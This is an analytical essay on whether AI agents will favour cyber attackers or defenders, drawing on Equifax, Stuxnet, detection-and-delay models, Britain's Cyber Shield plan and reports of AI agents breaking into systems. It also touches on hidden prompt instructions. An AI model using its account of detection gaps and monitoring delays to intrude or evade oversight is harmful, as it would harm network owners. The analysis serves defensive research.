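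The American credit agency Equifax had money, staff and a warning, and still failed to keep attackers out. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, software that Equifax used in its web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which passed the notice around the company and patched within days, but missed one application in an old part of its network. Intruders got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not shut it down until 30 July. By then the intruders had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

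Equifax's method of patching depended on employees knowing which software ran where. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight deficiencies in that method and recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory, but the company missed the deadlines. Two executives shared responsibility for its IT and security, and their departments communicated badly. After the breach, three senior executives left and Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.57 for each person whose records the intruders took.

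One objection to this forecast is that attacks costing almost nothing per victim existed long before AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware program that spread between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Late adopters have lived with automatic attacks for years, and the world still works. Murphy and Stone mention self-spreading programs as an exception to their claim that attacks needed people. But WannaCry relied on one flaw, which Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so up-to-date computers were immune. An agent that can look for a different way into each company would be harder to shut out.

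Late adopters also get some improvements without any effort. A small company that rents its servers from Google or gives its staff Apple phones benefits from those companies' security teams. Murphy and Stone reply that many customers run so much of their own software that they still need to invest in protecting it.

### Attackers have bosses too

Taken literally, the claim that attack is the attacker's only job is false. Criminal groups and spy agencies are organisations with budgets and staff problems. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. Ablon and Bogart (2017), whom Murphy and Stone cite, found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that the people who did this work stayed up to date for only about three years. Legitimate software companies want to hire many of the same people and can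 offer them a comfortable life without the risk of prison.

Attackers also have political problems. American prosecutors can pursue suspects abroad, and in 2025 they announced the arrest of an alleged Chinese hacker travelling in Italy. Governments that tolerate hackers at home may still pressure them to avoid a diplomatic crisis. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, the alleged attackers said they had not intended to cause widespread shortages, and the Russian government was reportedly displeased with them.

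A working exploit also doesn't always mean that the attack has achieved its purpose. WannaCry's makers could clearly see that their exploit worked, on hundreds of thousands of machines. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000, so if its makers wanted money, it failed badly.

These replies weaken the maxim more than they weaken Chismon's argument about AI. A criminal group that can't hire enough people can use agents instead, and its boss doesn't need a board's permission to let an agent act recklessly on someone else's network. Murphy and Stone also doubt that fear of retaliation will restrain attackers as their number grows. A single group can undermine an understanding among the others by ignoring it, and the Colonial Pipeline case suggests that attackers may not know how much damage they are about to do.

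Defenders have resources that attackers lack. The law is on their side, they can ask governments and suppliers for help, and together they have a great deal of money. Above all, they control the system: a company can retire an old server or delete a feature nobody uses, while an intruder has to work with what is there. Flake rejected the fatalism of security chiefs who told him they would always have many bugs whatever they did. Heaton points out that a director can approve a patching window in an afternoon, which no AI product can do. If defence is mainly a political problem, a defender with authority can solve much of it by using that authority, which Equifax had before its breach but did not use until afterwards.

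### The attempt to automate defence

The agency that published Chismon's warning is also trying to overcome the problem he described. Britain's Cyber Shield programme would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. The plan described in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* pairs "red" agents that probe systems with "blue" agents that defend them. The organisations that own the systems would stay in control of the agents.

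The division between red and blue agents fits Chismon's argument fairly well. Red agents do the same kind of work as attackers and get the same clear signals. The programme has furthest to go with blue agents, which have the difficult task of acting on live systems. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists other functions the NCSC wants, including agents that share what they learn between organisations and rapid national measures such as blocking malicious web domains. Such a block is fairly predictable and easy to reverse, so it does well on two of Chismon's tests, but it does badly on reach. If an agent blocked a payment company's domain by mistake, shops across the country might be affected at once.

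Security specialists welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations could keep up. One, from the security company Illumio, told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would stop defence from working at machine speed. Another, from the training company Immersive, asked whether anyone would act on what the scanners found. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing (authorised break-ins) at CybaVerse, said that many organisations are breached through weak passwords and bad configuration, which an AI agent would often not flag.

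Jepson may underestimate the agents. Martin reported that when models from several leading AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. A red agent could presumably find the same openings, but someone would still have to get the staff to change their passwords.

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May 2026 that the system should be operating within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's plan, published in July, gave no timetable. The official case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how a joint team from the NCSC and the science ministry has begun testing advanced models in the government's own defences. The NCSC expects to need "significant progress in research" before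 some of Cyber Shield's functions are possible, while attackers can use the models already on sale.

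## The view that intruders are at a disadvantage once inside

People who hunt for intruders have long argued that the advantage shifts to the defender once an intruder is inside, because the intruder still has many steps to complete on somebody else's network. The arguments for the attacker's advantage mostly concern getting in, since defenders have more flaws than they can find and many reasons to leave known ones unfixed.

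### The intruder's dilemma

Richard Bejtlich (2009), a specialist in detecting intrusions, reduced this argument to two slides in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. He had made the argument three years earlier and felt he was making no progress. The first slide gave the usual maxim that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. The second described the "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response.

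A sign of an intrusion might be a login at four in the morning or a program that nobody remembers installing. An intruder leaves several signs on a single machine and more on each additional one, so "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice." Suppose an intruder leaves ten signs per machine and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing at least one is 40% after one machine and 99.4% after ten. The same arithmetic makes a system with many ways in hard to defend, but here it works against the intruder, who has to keep every sign from being noticed.

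In *Five Lies & a Truth* (2022), David Bianco called the same idea the "attacker's dilemma". He gave the talk while working for Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software. Bianco argued that even a zero-day gives an intruder only a foothold. Defenders who can't recognise an unknown exploit may still recognise what intruders usually do next. Detection also forces the attacker to replace any tool or server that defenders have learned to block.

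Attackers can't replace everything at once. In *C2*, a post to the Dailydave mailing list, Dan Guido (2014) argued that attackers also have limited resources, so they favour the techniques that work in the most situations, which makes them easier to predict.

Defenders also control the network in which the intruder operates. They decide which machines can talk to each other and what software runs on them, and they can openly record almost anything that happens there. Lohn gives the example of searching a gigabyte of software for flaws. The owner can do this without hiding, but an intruder would risk detection by scanning the software on the spot or copying it out to scan elsewhere. An AI attacker may therefore have to rely on a small model on the victim's machine or limit its messages to a larger one outside. Attackers can study open-source software on their own machines without this risk.

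Defenders have an advantage inside their own network only if they know it well. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his staff took the time to learn a network better than the people who designed and defended it. According to Joyce, the owners knew which technologies they had meant to use, while his team knew "the technologies that are actually in use".

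### Making attacks too expensive

In *The worst truism in information security*, the software engineer Alex Gaynor gives a different reason for disliking the maxim. If one flaw makes a system insecure, and every large system has flaws, then no large system is secure and there is little point in trying to secure one. Experienced practitioners instead ask what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain. On that view, defenders win "when they make compromising a system more expensive than it is profitable".

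Several precautions improve security without removing any flaws, so counting the remaining flaws misses their benefit. Sandboxing confines a program so that an intruder who hijacks it can reach little else without a second flaw. Hashing stores passwords in a scrambled form, which makes a stolen list less valuable. Monitoring forces intruders to work more stealthily, which takes time and skill, or get caught.

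Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of bringing in $50,000. It brings in $20,000 on average, so it is profitable. If hashing cuts the prize to $30,000 and monitoring cuts the chance of success to 20%, the attack brings in only $6,000 on average, which is less than it costs, even though the flaw is still there.

The weakness of this approach is that defenders have to guess what attackers can do and what they want. Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get round, and recommends authorised attacks to test them. A company that has prepared for amateurs will be poorly protected against the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Making attacks harder deters criminals looking for a profit, but it may do little against a determined government.

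### What Stuxnet cost

The United States and Israel designed Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Some scholars cited it as proof that attack is easy online, and others as proof that it is hard. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) tried to work out what Stuxnet had cost each side.

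Slayton, of Cornell University, defined the balance as the value of the attack to the attacker minus its cost, compared with the value of the defence to the defender minus its cost. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), her summary for policymakers, explains that skilled labour dominated the costs on both sides. The attackers needed hackers to find and use zero-days and nuclear engineers who understood enrichment, while the defenders needed people to run and protect the computers.

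The attackers' main expense was gathering intelligence. To sabotage a centrifuge without anyone noticing, they had to know details such as how Iran controlled the pressure inside it. Engineers often pass this kind of knowledge to one another without writing it down, so hacking won't uncover it. Someone has to spy on the ground, which is expensive and dangerous.

Slayton estimated that the Stuxnet attack cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence only tens of millions. The attack set back Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

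But both sides seemed to value the programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either had spent, so Slayton doubted that their leaders had thought much about the cost. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion. This crude calculation suggests that an attack can cost ten times as much as the defence, achieve little and still be worth the money to the attacker.

Slayton argued more broadly that attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are often simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly. Copying files may require little more than getting in, whereas breaking a machine without being noticed requires understanding how it works. An organisation that handles complicated technology well can also achieve the same result with fewer people, whether it is attacking or defending. Slayton therefore thinks the balance between attackers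 and defenders should be discussed only for particular adversaries with particular goals.

Brandon Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. The operation was enormous, while the target was isolated from other networks and cheap to protect. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, replied that people study unusual events such as the Cuban missile crisis because they matter, and that many states want to cause physical damage through computers. Russia had already caused blackouts in Ukraine this way in December 2015 and December 2016.

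Valeriano also hoped that military exercises could provide better numbers. In 2015 Slayton had asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, and learned that nobody counted them because doing so would have distracted the people trying to break in. Her own figures are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

Her reply justifies the choice of Stuxnet, but one case can show only that attack sometimes costs more than defence. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a middle position in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017). He still held that attack is generally easier than defence on the internet, but agreed that the two are more evenly matched when governments attack, because finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of the work.

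Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, had earlier used Stuxnet to argue that intruders have to limit themselves. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, he noted that the US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's programme, in addition to its spy agencies' existing resources. Natanz was poorly defended, with default passwords and known flaws left unpatched. Even so, the attackers spent years on reconnaissance and designed Stuxnet to make enrichment less efficient instead of wrecking the plant. Lindsay inferred that they feared discovery, which would mean that the possibility of detection protected Natanz before anyone there had detected anything.

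Kello replied that Stuxnet had destroyed hundreds of centrifuges, and that the Shamoon virus had disabled tens of thousands of machines at the world's largest oil company. He thought fear of retaliation might explain the absence of worse attacks, and asked, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" Shamoon is a real problem for Lindsay's argument, because an attacker who wants to wreck everything at once has to stay hidden only until the attack begins, while one who wants to do slow damage has to stay hidden throughout.

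### Lohn's model of defence in depth

Stuxnet's makers could not risk many failures. AI might let attackers make thousands of attempts, each different, and layers of imperfect defences might not hold against them. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated what it would take for such defences to hold.

In one version of the model, no defence has to hold. Each only delays the intruder, and the defender wins by noticing the intruder in time. The model uses these quantities:

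- n is the number of defences an intruder has to get past, one after another.
- N is the number of attacks, each independent of the others.
- τ (tau) is the time an intruder takes to get past one defence.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which the defender detects an intruder at work on a defence. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, an earlier paper, defined it as one divided by the average time to detect.
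- L is the chance that at least one attack gets past every defence undetected.

The product λτ is therefore the time to get past a defence divided by the average time to detect the intruder. If it is above 1, the defender usually detects the intruder before the intruder gets past.

Suppose detection is equally likely at every moment. The chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is then e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of getting past all n is e^(−λτn). This is the earlier formula q^k, with speed now determining q. For N attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

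L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

If an intruder needs an hour to pass each of ten defences, and the defender needs an hour on average to notice, then λτ is 1 and the intruder has a 37% chance of passing each defence. The chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 22,000. In 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.4%. The table shows the results for other values.

| Situation | Defences (n) | Speed ratio (λτ) | Attacks (N) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
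|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| A thousand times as many attacks | 10 | 1 | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |
| The same, with seven more defences | 17 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 4.1% |
| Intruders twice as fast | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| The same, with twice as many defences | 20 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4.4% |

When success is rare, L is roughly N × e^(−λτn). Risk grows in proportion to the number of attacks, but falls exponentially with the product of the defender's relative speed and the number of defences. A defender whose relative speed halves can therefore restore the old level of safety by doubling the number of defences.

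Because of the exponent, a small change in relative speed also has the same effect as a very large change in the number of attacks. With ten defences, doubling the intruders' speed helps them as much as launching 148 times as many attacks. With twenty defences and the same starting ratio, it helps as much as launching 22,000 times as many. Adding seven defences is enough to offset a thousandfold increase in attacks.

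If both sides become faster by the same factor, λτ stays the same. Attackers can then launch more attacks each year, but a few extra defences make up for that. Lohn considers this good news for defenders, and it is, as long as they keep up. If intruders become ten times as fast and detection doesn't improve, the defender in the example needs 100 defences instead of ten. Few organisations could run that many, since each one tends to slow down or annoy staff.

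The result also depends on the defences being different from one another. Lohn's earlier paper showed how to allow for defences that tend to fail together. In the example, if an intruder who has passed the first defence has a 55% chance of passing each later one, instead of 37%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds rises from 4.4% to 82%. Similarity among attacks matters too, because copies of a worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI would help attackers by making their attempts more varied.

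In another version, intruders learn from their failures, but persistence helps them little because each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection. Once an intruder is detected, the defender throws them out and repairs everything. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break and then stays broken for that intruder. With 15 defences and 100,000 attackers, the chance that anyone gets through is still below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers raises it to just under 9%, whereas doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in 100 million.

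The 2019 paper contains a less hopeful version, in which all the intruders attack the same set of defences and whatever one breaks stays open until the defender repairs it. The number of defences must then exceed

N × (time to find and repair a broken defence) ÷ (time to break one)

If 20 intruders each take one hour to break a defence that takes ten hours to repair, an organisation needs more than 200 defenders. Lohn compared this to "whack-a-mole" and thought it hopeless for organisations with many enemies unless they can both slow intruders down a great deal and find and repair damage quickly.

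### Detection needs somebody to look

All this assumes that the defender is watching. Bejtlich acknowledged that detection depends on how much the security team can see, and that the team seldom owns the computers it has to watch. In *APT*, another post to Dailydave, Andreas Lindh (2014) found the views of a "Richard", apparently Bejtlich, rather utopian. Intruders can hide in encrypted traffic, and Lindh guessed that at most 10% of organisations inspected it.

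According to more recent figures reported by Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI for security teams, the median time before anyone noticed an intruder rose from 11 to 14 days, and in 48% of cases in 2025 the victim learned of the breach from an outsider. If detection were equally likely every day, an intruder who finished within a day would have a 95% chance of finishing unnoticed, given a median of 14 days. The true chance could be higher, because the median excludes intrusions that were never discovered.

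Defenders therefore have to create the intruder's dilemma. Equifax could have created it at any time during the 78 days its intruders were inside. Bejtlich hoped the idea would at least help security teams argue for access to the information they needed. AI may help more, since it can investigate alerts at night for a company that cannot afford a night shift. Lohn adds that if false alarms take little effort to check, defenders can make their alarms more sensitive.

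### When an attack takes minutes

Bianco has since revised his argument. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, he writes that AI agents can complete in minutes an attack that used to take days or weeks, and can work on hundreds of machines at once. Attackers can also succeed despite frequent failures. If each campaign has a 95% chance of failing, 14 independent campaigns still give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

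Bianco still thinks the dilemma holds. A fast, thorough agent may leave more traces than a careful person, and once defenders identify its methods, they can share them and block them everywhere. He also expects agents to fall for decoys, such as fake passwords and servers that no employee has reason to touch. Tests of AI attackers can check this prediction. If agents are as predictable as Bianco believes, their attacks are not independent, contrary to Lohn's model, and defenders are better off than Lohn assumed.

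Detecting an agent is useful only if somebody stops it in time. An alert that arrives an hour late does not help against a ten-minute attack. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco therefore wants machines to investigate and respond on their own, within limits people approve in advance. Staff would supervise the machines and overrule them when necessary.

This is a large concession, because Bejtlich (2009) had argued in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* that automated defences are the easiest to beat, since an intruder can practise against them until something works. He wanted people to deal with whatever got through. Bianco's plan is also open to Chismon's objection that an automatic response can itself cause an outage. Defenders may have to automate the actions that are most dangerous to get wrong in order to keep the advantage inside their networks.

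Defenders can instead slow the intruder down. Lohn's examples include locking an account after several wrong passwords, and holding up a large file transfer or the encryption of a disk until a person approves it. In the model, the chance of detection depends on the total time the intruder spends inside, so one long delay is as good as many short ones that add up to the same time. If an agent passes ten defences in six minutes each, and the defender needs an hour on average to notice, the agent has a 37% chance of finishing undetected. If the last step is a large file transfer that has to wait nine hours for approval, the chance falls to 1 in 22,000.

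That figure makes the defender's position look better than it is, because an intruder who is waiting does little that can be detected, and a tired manager may approve the transfer without checking it. Delays also hold up honest employees, who will complain about them. Still, the defender doesn't have to match the agent's speed everywhere, and can limit delays to the few actions that could do serious harm and that staff seldom need in a hurry. Intruders often work slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

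### Attacks with only one step

The argument that defenders have the advantage is weakest when an attacker has nothing more to do after getting in. With a single defence and λτ equal to 1, each attack has a 37% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 99%.

Heartbleed was close to this. Lohn explains that websites often keep many customers' information on the same server, which has to let each customer in to see their own, so the attacker starts where the data is. Checks on visitors' input and web application firewalls can add a layer or two, but hardly the ten or twenty that make the model so favourable to defenders.

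Gaynor's approach is more helpful here. A company can make a theft less valuable by hashing its passwords or keeping old records off the public server. An intruder would then have to find a way from that server to the next machine, and would be back in the position Bejtlich described.

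## The view that the advantage passes to defenders as both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more while the ratio between their budgets stays the same. They concluded that attackers usually gain at first and defenders gain later. If they are right, AI that makes everyone better at finding flaws could harm security for a while and then greatly improve it.

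A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so extending it along the other half much more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

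### Running out of flaws

In their model of software, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is therefore

A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table shows the results for a system with 100 flaws. The last column gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day against that defender.

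| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Finds needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

When each side has found ten flaws, one more find gives the attacker 0.9 of a zero-day on average, while one more find by the defender takes away only 0.1. At 50 flaws each, an extra find is worth the same to both. At 90 each, an extra find gives the attacker only 0.1 of a zero-day on average, while one by the defender takes away 0.9. An article in War on the Rocks describes the end point, where defenders find every flaw and "leave behind nothing for the attacker to exploit."

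This is compatible with Anderson's pessimism, because his defender, Brian, found only 1% of a million bugs in a year, which puts him at the very start of the curve.

Coverage asymmetry makes the later part of the curve less reassuring than it looks. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has the one the defender missed. The chance that the attacker has a zero-day was also 99% when each side had found only one flaw. The difference is that the attacker now has to find nearly every flaw in the system to be fairly sure of one that works, which would deter thieves long before it stopped governments.

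Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold. The first is that fully covering a weak point makes it safe, and the second is that the defender has the resources to fully cover every weak point. The third is that the attacker has gaps to use until the defender does so, and the fourth is that an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. A land border meets these conditions if the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

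In missile defence, the advantage probably doesn't pass to defenders as both sides invest more. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and every missile that gets through strikes the ship. On average, two missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and 200 get through if it fires 1,000. More spending on both sides always helps the attacker in this example, because an interceptor can be used only once, whereas a software patch keeps working.

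### When an attacker gives up

Defenders may not need to find every flaw if they can make searching not worth the attacker's effort. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) worked out when an attacker would stop looking. They used a Stackelberg game, in which one player, here the defender, commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. They had in mind attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but attackers and defenders compete over ordinary software flaws in the same way.

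The model uses these quantities:

- a is the effort the attacker puts into searching.
- r is the rate at which each unit of that effort finds the flaw.
- c is the cost of each unit of effort.
- v is what the attacker gains per unit of time while the exploit works.
- m is the rate at which the defender finds and removes the flaw before any attack.
- μ (mu) is the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a break-in.

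The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra ÷ (ra + m), and can then use it for an average time of 1/μ. The attacker's expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra ÷ (ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort brings in vr ÷ (mμ) per unit, and later units bring in less. If even the first unit earns no more than it costs, the attacker does best to stay at home. This happens when

m × μ ≥ vr ÷ c

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, θ. A defender can reach it by finding flaws faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. Faster repair helps because an exploit that works for an hour is worth less to an attacker than one that works for a year.

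The next table uses the paper's illustrative values of v = 4, r = 1 and c = 1, which give a threshold of 4. It keeps the repair rate at 1.

| Defender's discovery rate (m) | Attacker's most profitable effort (a) | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

At first, the attacker works harder as the defender improves. A modest effort is enough to beat a slow defender. Against a faster one, more effort is worthwhile until the chance of winning becomes too small to justify it. In the table, the chance of a break-in falls from 75% to 50% even though the attacker works harder, so a company that sees more attacks after spending more on security might wrongly think it has wasted its money.

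The formula also implies that the defender can gain when AI speeds up both sides equally. In the second row, the chance of a break-in is 50%. If AI doubles the attacker's search rate and the defender's discovery and repair rates, the left side of the condition quadruples while the threshold only doubles, and the chance of a break-in falls to 29%. If AI instead quadruples all three rates, the attacker gives up.

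Equal progress helps the defender only if the defender also repairs faster and attacks don't become much cheaper. If only the two search rates rise, the chance stays at 50% however good the tools become. It also stays at 50% if all the rates rise but AI cuts the cost of the attacker's effort by the same factor.

Better attackers can also make full deterrence no longer worth its cost. Suppose a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, and repair is too expensive to improve. Full deterrence is then worthwhile only if each extra unit of discovery costs no more than 1. If attackers become twice as good at searching, the limit falls to 0.5. A defender who pays 0.8 per unit would have chosen full deterrence before, but would now stop short of it and accept some break-ins.

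When attacks are very cheap, defenders may do best to spend only on repair. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, a defender who could buy faster repair spent nothing extra on discovery and expected 0.30 units of time under compromise. A defender who could buy only discovery expected 0.79 units and paid more overall.

### When attackers multiply

One flaw can attract many attackers, especially once criminals start sharing or selling an exploit. In a 2026 campaign against flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, a single attacker used hundreds of AI agents and first broke in within four hours. The attacker broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) mention the campaign in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* as an example of the speed they wanted to model.

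In their model, new flaws keep appearing. The defender finds each one after a random delay and queues it for patching. Meanwhile, attackers find it too, and each attacker attracts others, exploits the flaw and leaves. While the flaw stays open, the number of attackers grows at the rate each one attracts others minus the rate each one leaves.

Because flaws queue, patching takes longer than you would expect from the patching rate alone. If a team can patch one flaw a week and 0.8 new ones arrive each week, a flaw spends an average of five weeks waiting and being patched. This time depends on the effective patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the arrival rate, or 0.2 flaws a week here.

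The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and the effective patching rate, so fast discovery can't make up for slow patching, or the reverse. The first two rows of this table are a worked example from Cosandal and colleagues, and the rest apply their formula to other cases.

| What AI changes | Attackers' growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Average exploits per flaw |
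|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attackers arrive, and defenders find and patch flaws, twice as fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No finite average |
| The same, but the defender moves effort from patching to discovery | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 |
| As in the second row, but attackers also finish and leave twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 7 |
| Everything doubles, including the arrival of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

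In the second row, both sides have doubled their capabilities and the defender is far worse off. If the unit of time is a week, the number of attackers on an open flaw doubles every 1.26 weeks, while the number of flaws the defender has yet to find takes 1.39 weeks to halve. Most flaws are found quickly and exploited only a limited number of times, but the few that stay hidden for long attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit.

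In the third row, the defender's problem seems to be mainly that it divides its capacity poorly between discovery and patching. Patching has become much faster than it needs to be, while discovery lags behind. Cosandal and colleagues proved that a defender with a fixed total capacity does best to make discovery and effective patching equally fast. Doing so here brings the average down to about four, compared with the original 34. This assumes that a company can turn patching capacity into discovery capacity, which may be easier with AI agents than with people.

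The bad result is also sensitive to Cosandal and colleagues' decision to double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish. In the fourth row attackers finish sooner, so they have less time to attract others and the average falls to seven. In the last row the only change is that everything happens twice as fast, so security is exactly as good as before.

Agents make the supply of attackers much larger, but not endless. In a version of the model where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average number of exploits stays finite. This change affects the warning about bottlenecks less than it affects the infinite average.

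### What researchers expect of AI

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, with a possible shift towards defenders later. The advantage also moves from attackers to defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but for partly different reasons.

Most defensive tools also work for attackers. A tool that finds flaws for a company to fix can also find them for a thief, and an AI agent that installs patches across a network could install malware instead. Guo and colleagues list many such pairs of uses and conclude that improving defensive AI will often improve attacks too. When both sides have the same tool, attackers get ahead because they can act on what they find at once, while defenders have to test a fix and get it installed.

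They argue on economic grounds that, early on, extra spending by attackers raises the chance of a successful attack by more than the same extra spending by defenders lowers it. The same is true in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model until each side has found half the flaws. Guo and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more slowly but did not measure either effect.

They also suggested that AI tools, being partly random, might lead attackers and defenders to different flaws in the same program. Garfinkel and Dafoe had already assumed in their basic model that the two sides' finds are unrelated, but they thought automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do. That would help defenders, perhaps enough to cancel the attackers' early gains. So the length of the attackers' phase depends partly on how often the two sides' tools find the same flaws.

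For the longer term, Guo and colleagues pointed to early access to new models for defenders, patches that AI writes and checks automatically, and tougher law enforcement. They also had hopes for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. Proving this for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts tens of person-years. If AI did most of that work, many more programs could have the kind of assurance Schell wanted for his security kernel.

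Lohn treats the outcome as open even if AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders if, as is commonly believed, the best attackers can get into anything given enough time, but that requires a large supply of undiscovered flaws. Defenders using AI at scale might find most of those flaws, and provably secure designs would leave fewer to find. Then "even expert or superhuman AI attackers" could end up "empty handed".

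*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes contests between AI agents, disputes that attackers must have the advantage even now. In these contests, attacks with several stages often failed to finish within the 15 minutes allowed, while defending agents were often quicker to find and block a dangerous input, though this sometimes interrupted a service. The contests leave out the months that a real organisation may take to install a patch, and that delay is a large part of the case for expecting attackers to gain first.

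Early evidence from large software makers is encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that American technology firms with early access to a powerful model for finding flaws more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, and that attackers did not exploit more of them. But these firms had a head start and are among the best placed to reach the defenders' phase.

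### When flaws don't run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear during the contest, but said that in the long run defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers add them. Suppose a company finds 90% of its open flaws each year, but its developers add 20 new ones. The number open at the start of each year settles at about 22, of which 20 are new. Finding all the open flaws each year, instead of 90%, would remove only the other two. The company would then gain more by searching new code before releasing it, when attackers cannot yet use the flaws.

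Majumdar and Chavan found a similar limit for systems that keep growing. If every flaw has some lasting chance of being discovered and repairs are permanent, the defender eventually fixes each flaw, but the system may still have other open flaws at every moment.

The last flaws may also be much harder to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that each unit of effort finds a new flaw until none remain, although they report that diminishing returns would not change the overall pattern. Suppose instead that each search finds one of 100 flaws at random, possibly one the defender already knows about. Finding the first 90 takes 226 searches on average, and finding the last ten takes another 293. The defender can avoid most of this work if one repair fixes a whole family of flaws, as in Anderson's compiler example. With ten families of ten, fixing all 100 flaws takes about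 29 searches on average.

Guo and colleagues leave open whether AI tools will reach a point where finding further flaws becomes extremely expensive. Reaching that point would be harmless if attackers had the same tools as defenders and no more money, because neither side would find the remaining flaws, but it would be dangerous if an attacking government could afford to keep searching after a software company had stopped.

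The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but customers still have to install the patch, which takes hospitals an average of 471 days according to Guo and colleagues. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If a maker finds and patches 90 flaws in a year and a hospital installs none of the patches, better searching has given attackers 90 published ways in. Organisations that install patches late may therefore be worse off while the software itself is improving.

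The scaling argument depends on defenders increasing their spending along with attackers, which the late adopters that Murphy and Stone describe may not do.

Fixing a flaw protects against everyone who might use it, but an employee who spots one fraudulent phone call may still fall for the next. In that respect, fraud looks more like missile defence than a search for flaws, and further investment by both sides may never start to favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe left this case for future work. It appears to matter, since Guo and colleagues cite a 260% rise from 2022 to 2023 in voice phishing, in which fraudsters trick people by phone.

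### How long attackers might stay ahead

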